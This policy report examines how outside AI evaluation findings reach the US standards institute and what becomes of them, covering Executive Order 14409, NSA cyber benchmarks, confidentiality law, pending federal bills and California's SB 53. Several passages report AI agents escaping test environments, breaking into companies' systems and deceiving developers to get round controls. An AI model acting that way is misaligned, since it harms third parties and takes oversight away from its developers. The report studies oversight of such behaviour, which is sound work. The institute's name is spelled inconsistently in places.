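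The GSA could decline to offer a model that leaks data in tests, or ask the company to fix it first. But NIST describes the agreement only as support for evaluation and announced no minimum score, so the GSA could still buy a model that tests badly. If the GSA refused, the company could sell the same model to anyone outside the federal government, though losing a large customer may matter more to a company than a small fine.

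### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered a second system of testing, led by security agencies, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Much of the order concerns defending government computers. It also creates a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes. Section 3 covers the testing of AI models.

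Section 3 first directs the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to lead the development of a classified set of benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The three lead agencies must consult NIST, among other agencies.

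The agencies also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order gives no number for it. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting Cairncross, Kratsios, the director of CISA and others. The benchmarks measure only hacking, so a model that was dangerous only because of its biological knowledge would not meet the definition.

A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer together choose these partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. For example, if a company planned to give a covered model to several banks on 1 March 2027, the government could start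 testing it on 30 January. The public might get the model weeks later or not at all.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. The final limit leaves time for the quicker tests that the British institute described in 2024, but the most thorough tests alone can take several weeks. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review may be too short to find some risks. It also noted that developers can decline to take part, that the criteria may be too narrow, and that the order relies on existing funds.

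The last part of Section 3 of the order rules out reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so an agency cannot use it to make developers get approval before a release. Congress could still require approval by law, and the order does not change agencies' powers under other laws.

Developers may still feel pressure to cooperate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking skills. A company aware of this may well decide that volunteering for a test is safer than surprising the government with a release.

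### The framework of August 2026

The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to finish the benchmarks and the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official announced that the test details were final (Rozen 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results.

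Days before the announcement, Anthropic had disclosed that some of its models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had also reported that one of its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about the government's tests on 4 August and, according to The Information, also invited OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the tests at the White House the week before.

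The government does not appear to have published the framework since then. Some of it may never become public, because the benchmarks are classified and the order does not require agencies to publish the rest. It is not publicly known which companies have submitted models or whether the NSA has designated any as covered. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the most likely candidates, but their invitations to discuss the tests are not evidence that they took them.

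CAISI still has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, according to an October Reuters report. It may run unclassified tests alongside the NSA's classified ones or lend staff to the NSA, but the administration has not made the division of labour clear. Some officials had complained in June that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

### The reported halt to public reports

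The claim that the White House stopped CAISI from publishing comes from a *Wall Street Journal* article by Amrith Ramkumar, published on 9 June 2026. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, cited it in his *CAISI Letter* (2026). According to Gizmodo's summary, the *Journal* relied on unnamed sources and described a "pause" in public reports while agencies put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction to pause. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies.

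Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Kratsios in a 30 June letter to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek's security flaws helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

CAISI was publishing again within weeks. It finished the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The joint report on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. CAISI later published an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and the advice on incidents and the draft on uplift followed in the autumn. The Associated Press's claim in November that the institute had "stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad.

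However, all three models that CAISI assessed in these reports are Chinese. Every model evaluation on NIST's list since the institute became CAISI in 2025 concerns a Chinese model. The list also includes a joint British and American test of a model before its release, from the institute's first period, under Biden. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so it had kept most of its results private even before the reported pause.

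The White House most likely paused all reports on models for a few weeks and then allowed those on Chinese models to resume, though it may never have meant to stop the reports on Chinese models. Either would explain why members of Congress were still asking in August about missing reports on certain AI systems. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute.

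Some results for American models still reach the public as comparisons in assessments of other models. The GLM-5.2 assessment gave the ExploitBench score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the highest in the table above, even though Gizmodo reported that officials wanted the pause partly because they feared criminals could misuse models such as Mythos. The score is useful to researchers but is a poor substitute for a full report on Mythos. A member of Congress can learn from CAISI in some detail how GLM-5.2 handled sensitive questions about biology, but much less about what CAISI found in the unreleased American models it tested.

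### Should one agency set the test and apply it?

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* criticised the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. The federation, a policy research group, argued that nobody with the right expertise outside the process could catch a mistake. It also objected that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

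The order is not entirely clear about the director's role. The phrase "such a determination" comes just after mentions of the benchmarks, the threshold and the sharing of results. The federation takes the phrase to cover both the threshold and the decision on each model, while Budd thought it let the director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. On either reading, the NSA has more control than any other agency over what happens to the results.

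There is a good case for keeping much of this secret. A detailed public report on an unreleased model could show criminals which tasks it does best and give foreign spies a reason to steal it. Developers could train their models on public benchmarks. The NSA may also want to test models against weaknesses that it cannot reveal. Budd asked for more to be published, but he accepted part of this argument. He praised the agency's expertise and warned that adversaries might steal or tamper with American technology.

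But the tests can stay secret without one official both setting the threshold and applying it. The federation proposed that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which work under long-term government contracts. Many of their staff already handle classified work, and the centers' contracts limit their work for private clients, so they would not depend on money from the developers. Government agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. The federation compared this to FedRAMP, a federal programme in which outside assessors check cloud services before agencies use them. It also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

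The federation conceded that another layer of review would take time and money, but thought both manageable because the centers already have the contracts, staff and secure buildings. The time may be harder to find than the federation suggests if the assessors have to do their work within the same 30 days. The proposal also does more to secure independence from AI companies than from the government. The Defense Department would choose the assessors, who would check the judgement of the NSA, which is part of that department. Assessors who depend on the department for their next contract may hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong.

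A developer whose model the NSA wrongly designates as covered may lose up to 30 days and has good reason to complain. The developer has little reason to object if the NSA wrongly clears a dangerous model, and outsiders cannot see the test, so a second assessor would be most useful in that case. An outside evaluator who later found the model breaking into networks could also reveal the mistake, but the order gives that evaluator no right to have the NSA reconsider.

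## How outside findings reach the US institute and what becomes of them

CAISSI has no public channel for audit reports from outsiders. NIST's page for the institute describes it as industry's main point of contact for AI testing, but the only contact listed there is for media inquiries. Neither NIST's list of news about the institute, which runs to late November 2026, nor its wider list of AI news includes a form for submitting findings or a procedure for handling them. CAISSI may well have an unpublished internal procedure.

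No law requires CAISSI to respond to outside findings, either. Agencies must respond to significant comments when they propose binding rules, but CAISSI does not make binding rules. The Information Quality Act of 2000 comes closest, because it lets affected people ask a federal agency to correct information it has published. If CAISSI published a wrong score for a model, the developer could request a correction. The evaluator in the intrusion case probably could not, unless CAISSI had published something that the finding contradicted.

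Outsiders therefore have to use channels that serve other purposes.

| Channel | Who can use it | Who reads the material | What the public sees | Reply owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on draft guidance | Anyone | Staff who work on the draft | Sometimes the comments, always any new draft | None |
| Request for information | Anyone | Staff who work on the subject | Often the submissions | None |
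| Consortium | Member organisations | NIST staff and other members | Whatever NIST decides to publish | None by law |
| Research or data agreement | The organisation that signs it | NIST staff on the project | Usually little beyond an announcement | Only what the agreement requires |
| Informal contact | Anyone who knows whom to ask | The official who receives it | Normally nothing | None |

### Comments and requests for information

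NIST (2026) accepted feedback on the January draft on automated tests in any form, including bulleted lists and marked-up copies. It wanted comments from testers and from people who use evaluation reports, such as procurement staff. CAISI did not plan to publish the comments, but it warned that emails and attachments might still be subject to public disclosure.

Other parts of NIST are more open. For two drafts on protecting sensitive government information, NIST (2025) promised to post every comment with the contact details removed. NIST also posted submissions to a request for information under President Biden's executive order on AI, including one from Wichita State University and its partners. Posting comments lets anyone check whether NIST ignored a serious objection, which only NIST and the person who objected may know in the case of the January draft.

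The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also responded to the request. IAPS's *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* recommended giving outside auditors enough access, independence, expertise and resources to examine models properly. In October 2026 CAISSI and two other agencies advised AI companies to work with independent auditors. Many others besides IAPS had asked for this, so it is hard to credit IAPS in particular.

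In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) counted about 400 submissions to CAISI's request for information on the security of AI agents, which are systems that use tools and act with some independence. One question was how to measure an agent's security, which an evaluator could have answered with test results. CAISI was planning guidelines on the subject at the time, but they had not appeared in the institute's news by late November.

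CAISI also gathered views in person at three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after release. The resulting report, NIST AI 800-4 (NIST, 2026), combines participants' views with a literature review and records repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. It gives outsiders some evidence that NIST heard them, but it leaves the problems "for further investigation".

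### How the misuse guidelines changed

The institute's best-known draft is NIST AI 800-1, its guidelines on managing misuse risk. The first version, from July 2024, advised developers to work out how people might misuse a planned model, test for those risks, protect the weights from theft and deal with the risks before release. It also advised them to collect and respond to reports of misuse after release.

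In *GovAI Comments on NIST AI 800-1*, Schuett responded on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit in Oxford. The centre belonged to the institute's consortium and had already commented on two other NIST projects that year. Few independent researchers could spend so much time on unpaid comments.

In January 2025 the institute published a second draft that added appendices on hacking and on chemical and biological weapons, more detail on testing, and advice for companies other than the original developer. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it. For example, a model that repeats instructions from a widely available textbook adds little danger. Supporters of open-weight models had long argued for this comparison, because testing a model alone can make it look more dangerous than it is.

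Readers can compare the two drafts but cannot easily tell which comment led to which change. The guidelines also seem to have stalled. President Trump took office days after the second draft came out, and almost two years later NIST's news list does not include a final version.

NIST did finalize a related document, the generative AI profile, in July 2024, three months after the draft. The number of suggested actions fell from more than 400 to just over 200. This cut followed comments on the draft, although NIST's own editors may have wanted a shorter document anyway.

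### The draft on uplift

SP 2400-801, the November draft on measuring uplift, is the institute's only draft now open for comment. NIST calls it an "initial public draft", so it may revise the text more than once after comments close in February.

A simple example shows why outside experience would be useful. Suppose 12 of 40 volunteers complete a laboratory task with a model's help, and 6 of another 40 complete it with only a search engine. The model appears to double the success rate, from 15% to 30%, but with groups this small, the gap could easily be partly luck. Someone who has run such a study might also know that volunteers in the second group sometimes use AI secretly, which makes the model look less helpful than it is. NIST could use both points to improve its advice without accusing any developer of wrongdoing.

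The draft fits the intrusion case poorly because the model acted on its own and was not helping anyone. The January draft on automated tests was a better fit, but its comment period closed on 31 March 2026. An evaluator with a result in December would have to wait for another suitable draft or submit the result uninvited.

### The consortium and research agreements

Organisations can work more closely with the institute through a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Under this contract, a federal laboratory and an outside partner share staff, equipment or data. Money can go only from the partner to the laboratory, so an evaluator needs its own funding to take part.

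More than 290 organisations had joined the institute's AI consortium under such an agreement by March 2026, according to NIST. They included universities, research groups and AI companies. NIST has since reorganised the consortium to focus on "AI innovation and adoption", with six task groups on measurement and evaluation. These groups are suited to discussing how to test models, but it would be awkward to present a finding against one company there because its staff or competitors may be present.

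CAISI also had research or data agreements with individual evaluators. NIST named METR, which tests what AI agents can do on their own, the research organisation RAND, and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The agreements gave CAISI access to private benchmarks and let it share versions it had improved. An evaluator could therefore influence government tests of many models by lending CAISI a good benchmark. NIST's description of the agreements includes no promise to investigate a partner's findings about a particular model.

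The agreement with OpenMined addresses a different obstacle to testing. Developers often do not want to share their weights, and evaluators often do not want to share test questions that developers could train on. The agreement uses OpenMined's software, including PySyft, which lets researchers analyse data they cannot see or copy (Collins, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*).

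In a typical PySyft project, the data owner keeps the real data on its own server and gives the researcher a made-up sample with the same structure. The researcher writes code that works on the sample and sends it to the owner, who checks it, runs it on the real data and returns only the results. For the intrusion case, a similar arrangement might let CAISI check the developer's private test records without taking a copy. But the developer, as the data owner, would have to approve the code, so it could still refuse if it wanted to hide something.

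According to Collins, NIST plans to use what it learns from the project in voluntary standards and advice. That could make outside testing easier in future, but OpenMined's agreement does not help an evaluator who already has a finding and wants someone to read it.

Informal contact may work better than any formal channel. An evaluator who knows someone at CAISI can send a result on the day of the test and explain it by telephone. But this channel depends on personal connections and disappears when staff leave. Three senior officials are due to move to the White House, and evaluators who relied on them may need to find new contacts.

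### Confidentiality

The law on CRADAs bars the government from disclosing trade secrets or confidential business information that it receives from a partner. A federal laboratory can also keep results of the joint work secret for up to five years after they are produced, if they would have counted as trade secrets had they come from the partner.

Outside a CRADA, the main law on disclosure is the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the older requirement that disclosure cause substantial competitive harm. Commercial or financial information qualifies as confidential if its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. NIST lists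 confidential sharing of test results among the features of its agreements with developers, so a journalist who requests those results has little chance of getting them.

A university evaluator may have less protection than a developer. In *Washington Research Project v. HEW* (1974), a federal appeals court held that a noncommercial scientist's research designs were not trade secrets or commercial information. If a professor emails CAISI a detailed method for making a model attack a network, the government may therefore be unable to keep it secret under the exemption for trade secrets and commercial information. It would be safer to send a summary first and agree on how to handle the rest.

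The government can also classify information for national security reasons, but normally only if it owns, produces or controls that information. It cannot usually classify an evaluator's own report just because CAISI is interested in it, but it could classify its own follow-up tests. The TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI set up to pass findings to security agencies, includes the NSA and the Department of Energy. An evaluator without a security clearance might learn nothing about what those agencies did with its finding.

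CAISI has good reasons to protect working attacks and companies' trade secrets, but it could still publish how many outside reports it received, how many it checked and how long the checks took. Those numbers would reveal very little, and they would show evaluators whether sending a report was worthwhile.

### Reporting AI incidents to the government

Last summer's break-ins by AI agents gave the agencies a reason to think about reporting. NIST had already held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May, with more than 400 participants. One presentation, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguished information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. CAISSI shares information with its partners, but nobody has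 designated it to receive incident reports.

In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the workshop's report. NIST plans to update its general guide to handling cybersecurity incidents and may write new material for model developers. It also wants to clarify who is responsible when a developer, a company that deploys the model and a user are all involved in the same incident. The announcement includes an email address for questions and comments, which is useful for researchers, but NIST does not promise to act on what they report.

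By then NIST, NSA and CISA had published more specific advice. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate capable agents with little human supervision. The agencies advise limiting an agent's access to the internet, preparing to shut it down quickly and keeping evidence of what it did. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

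The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits or security measures. An example would be an agent in a test that searches the real internet for answers and breaks into a company's server. If an outsider tricks the agent into doing this, the agencies count the action as instructed, so the trick would be a matter for ordinary cybersecurity. They also define a near-miss, in which no incident happened but one was a foreseeable or imminent risk.

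The intrusion case meets neither definition, because the evaluator told the model to attack a practice network and the model stayed inside it. The developer's report is still wrong about what the model can do. The agencies wrote the practices for agents that escape control, but a model can also be dangerous while following instructions.

The agencies also advise organisations to create channels for affected third parties to report incidents, and to work with independent auditors and evaluators. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that these auditors would assess a company's controls and monitoring. He also relayed complaints that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too much on a few little-known research groups, such as METR, instead of established cybersecurity firms. A cybersecurity firm may be better at checking whether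 a test network is secure, while METR has more experience of how AI agents behave, so a developer could reasonably hire both.

### Proposals for a proper channel

The most detailed proposal borrows from software security, where researchers routinely report flaws to companies and give them time to fix the problem before publishing. Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025) argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI needs a similar system. They proposed a standard report in which the researcher identifies the model and version, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and would promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone it concerned.

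The promise of protection would matter in the intrusion case because the developer's terms of use may forbid the test. NIST says developers waive those terms for CAISI so it can try to get past their safeguards. An independent evaluator has no such waiver by default, so reporting a finding may mean admitting that it broke a contract.

The coordination centre addresses flaws that affect several companies, as they often do. A way of phrasing a request that gets past one model's safeguards may well work on competitors' models too. A researcher who tells only the first developer leaves the others exposed, and telling all of them separately takes time and risks a leak.

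One objection is that a centre open to everyone would receive a large number of weak reports, many of them written with AI. Staff would have to separate real dangers from minor complaints, such as a screenshot of a rude reply. A standard form would help, but someone would still have to pay for the sorting. It is also harder to agree on what counts as a flaw in a model than in a web browser. A developer may regard an answer about viruses as useful education, while a biosecurity researcher regards it as dangerous. Some flaws also have no quick fix, so a publication deadline could expose the public to a danger the developer does not yet know how to remove.

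The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed a larger role for the government. Its paper *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* recommended that Congress fund the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, to receive, sort and distribute reports on AI abilities with both civilian and harmful uses. It also recommended that Congress require developers of advanced models to report their own results on such abilities. This was meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the information became public. In September 2026, FAS also called for an independent clearinghouse for evaluations.

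A clearinghouse at BIS would suit the intrusion case well, because officials could warn hospitals and power companies that a model on sale can break into networks without help, even if the developer disputes the finding. But BIS can also penalise companies, which might make them more cautious about what they volunteer. Congress could reduce this problem by limiting how BIS uses voluntary reports, although developers might then hand over damaging results mainly to protect themselves from penalties. A single database of dangerous abilities would also be an attractive target for foreign spies.

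Dealing with a report also takes much more work than receiving it. Either kind of clearinghouse could collect hundreds of findings and leave most of them unread unless Congress set a deadline for responding, as it did for the Secretary of Transportation.

### The intrusion case today

Today, an outside evaluator with a finding to report would probably contact the developer first and then look for someone at CAISI. An official who took the finding seriously could repeat the test, and might be able to use a version of the model without safeguards if the developer had an agreement with CAISI. CAISI could share its results with the developer in confidence and with other agencies through TRAINS. The evaluator might hear nothing more and be unable to tell whether CAISI had confirmed the finding or had never read it.

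CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, belongs to TRAINS and also takes reports directly. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that CISA had added questions about attackers' techniques to its incident form. The form is of little use here because the only victim was a practice network that the evaluator built to be attacked.

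A mandatory reporting rule would not help much either. Congress ordered one in 2022 for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), operators will have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The rule was still pending White House review in November. It will apply to a power company that suffers an attack but not to a researcher who shows that such an attack is possible.

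CISA would be more useful if the model had got in through an unknown flaw in commercial software, such as a firewall. CISA helps researchers and software makers coordinate the disclosure of such flaws, and it can disclose a flaw itself after 45 days if the maker does not respond. This process has also covered some flaws in AI models. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, a partner of CISA at Carnegie Mellon University, published a note on two ways to bypass the safeguards of several companies' chatbots. In the intrusion case, the process could lead the maker to fix the firewall, but the developer's safety report would still contain the claim that its model cannot break into networks.

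The evaluator could also file a Freedom of Information Act request for CAISI's records about the finding. NIST would normally have 20 working days to decide whether to release them, and it could withhold anything confidential or classified. The evaluator could not legally require any other reply, and NIST could give this one without addressing whether the model can break into a network.

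## American laws and bills that would give audit findings legal force

No federal statute specifically regulates frontier models, so an outside evaluator can show that a model is dangerous without showing that its developer broke a federal law. NIST can use such a finding to improve its guidance but not to make rules. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service told Congress that it could keep this largely voluntary approach or require tests of some models before release. Members of both parties have since proposed requirements, but none had become law by early December. California and New York have passed their own laws, and the president wants to override such state laws.

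### The reporting rule of 2024

The federal government came closest to a binding rule in September 2024, under President Biden, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that American companies planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (calculations) report every three months. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to report too. The bureau would have asked how a company protected its model's weights and what its red teams had found, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

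Comments on the proposal closed that October. President Trump then withdrew the Biden order that had called for the reports, and the bureau never adopted the rule.

The proposal would have helped somewhat in the intrusion case, because officials could have compared the outside evaluator's result with the developer's own test records. But it only required developers to report. It did not give the bureau power to make them fix a model, and it made no provision for findings from outsiders.

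### Bills that would require tests before release

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has introduced two bills that would make the government's tests compulsory. His Secure A.I. Development Act of July 2026 would require developers to register frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before putting a model on the market. A company that failed to do so would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The bill would also create a risk board at NIST and databases of AI incidents.

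The text from Senator Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model by its abilities instead of the computing power used to train it. It covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health and safety. This definition would include a dangerous model trained with little computing power. But someone has to test a model to learn whether the law applies to it, and a developer may prefer not to test thoroughly. An outside finding could therefore be useful evidence that a company should have registered its model.

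The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that, under the bill, developers would not need government approval to release a model, and the government could not order them to fix a problem. The NSA's director would instead share guidance to "inform voluntary vendor actions". A developer could therefore release a model even after the NSA confirmed that the model could break into networks.

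Warner introduced the other bill with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, on 24 September (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would require companies to test new models for safety and security before release. It would also create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). The government would get access to a model 45 days before its release, which would leave more time for the slowest tests than the 30 days in Executive Order 14409. Companies would have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours in some cases.

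Warner asked the Senate on 29 September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and has long opposed strict rules on AI. His position is that American companies need a free hand to compete with China, according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a 'fundamental infrastructure' for every company*. Warner had predicted that the request would fail. The Senate has not held a vote that would show how many senators support the bill.

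Company leaders were at the White House on the same day to sign the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits. House Speaker Mike Johnson was with them and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would give the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, 90 days to set up a programme to test the most powerful models for dangerous behaviour. Companies that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

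The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the clearest path from test results to new rules. The department would give each developer a formal report on its model and arrange independent third-party assessments where feasible. Within 360 days of the bill's passage, it would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that drew on the test results. Congress could ignore the plan, but officials would still have to say what rules they thought the evidence supported.

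The bill went to Cruz's committee. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### Bills on auditors, incidents and blocked releases

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill in June 2026. It would have the American institute, then called CAISI, license private "independent verification organizations" to audit frontier developers. Developers would have to report any potential hazard an auditor found, and each violation could cost $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft would also establish CAISI in statute and have it receive accident reports.

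A licensing system would give audit findings an automatic legal effect, which they lack under the voluntary system. However, only findings from licensed auditors would count, so the evaluator in the intrusion case would still be sending CAISI an unsolicited email with no automatic legal effect. Licensing would also make CAISI responsible for the quality of auditors, which is a large new job for such a small body.

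Some in the industry objected to what one of them called the draft's "aggressive auditing regime", while a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, defines "critical safety incident" broadly (Representative Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* identifies four kinds of incident in the definition, three of which need not harm anyone: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls, and loss of control of a model. On the essay's reading, a model that breaks out of its test environment would meet the definition even if it did no damage.

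The essay also argues that the bill would give the government a lot of information but let it act only on large events. In the intrusion case, the government might not even learn much, because the model attacked a practice network as instructed and its developer never lost control of it.

The FRONTIER Act would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to report every year on whether AI auditors were still independent of the companies they audit. An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient, as the platform audits in Europe suggest. A yearly report would not remove that reason, but it could warn Congress about a loss of independence before it led to a scandal.

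A simpler House bill from 25 June would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Under such a law, outside audit findings would be useful mainly for checking companies that reported nothing.

In September, Senate negotiators from both parties worked on a draft that went further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. If a developer ignored an evaluator's warning and criminals then used the model to attack a hospital, the warning would be good evidence that the developer had not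 taken reasonable steps. The power to block releases would also let officials act before any attack. But the talks had stalled by 29 September, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections.

Others wanted stricter rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence and a new federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked for mandatory, independent audits of AI models and for the government, not companies, to set the safety standards. The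 source of the standards affects how useful the audits are, because an auditor who can check a company only against its own promises has little to check if the company promised little.

All these bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but the bills will have to go through the legislative process from the beginning.

### California's SB 53

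California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first American law written for frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

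SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

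A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces these risks. The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and check its safeguards. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

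SB 53 does not require a company to use outside evaluators, and a company could probably comply by reporting that none took part. But if its framework promises an outside test before every release, SB 53 makes that promise a legal duty. The company can still drop the promise by changing the framework, though it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

The state also receives reports that the public does not see. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority,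 such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

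California's definition of a reportable incident is narrower than the one in the FRONTIER Act. If an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers, as happened last summer, California might not receive a report if nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive its developer.

Unlike the federal government, California must let anyone report a critical safety incident, through a channel that SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public and has no duty to reply to them. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the office can share them with the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary without names.

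*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as trusting companies to choose their own safety practices while letting the government verify their claims. The approach is meant to produce evidence for better laws later, since legislating too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it depends on the verification. Singer and colleagues also conclude that California needs a stronger supply of evaluators and must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

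Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a prohibited false statement. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of yearly revenue. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is at least 3%.

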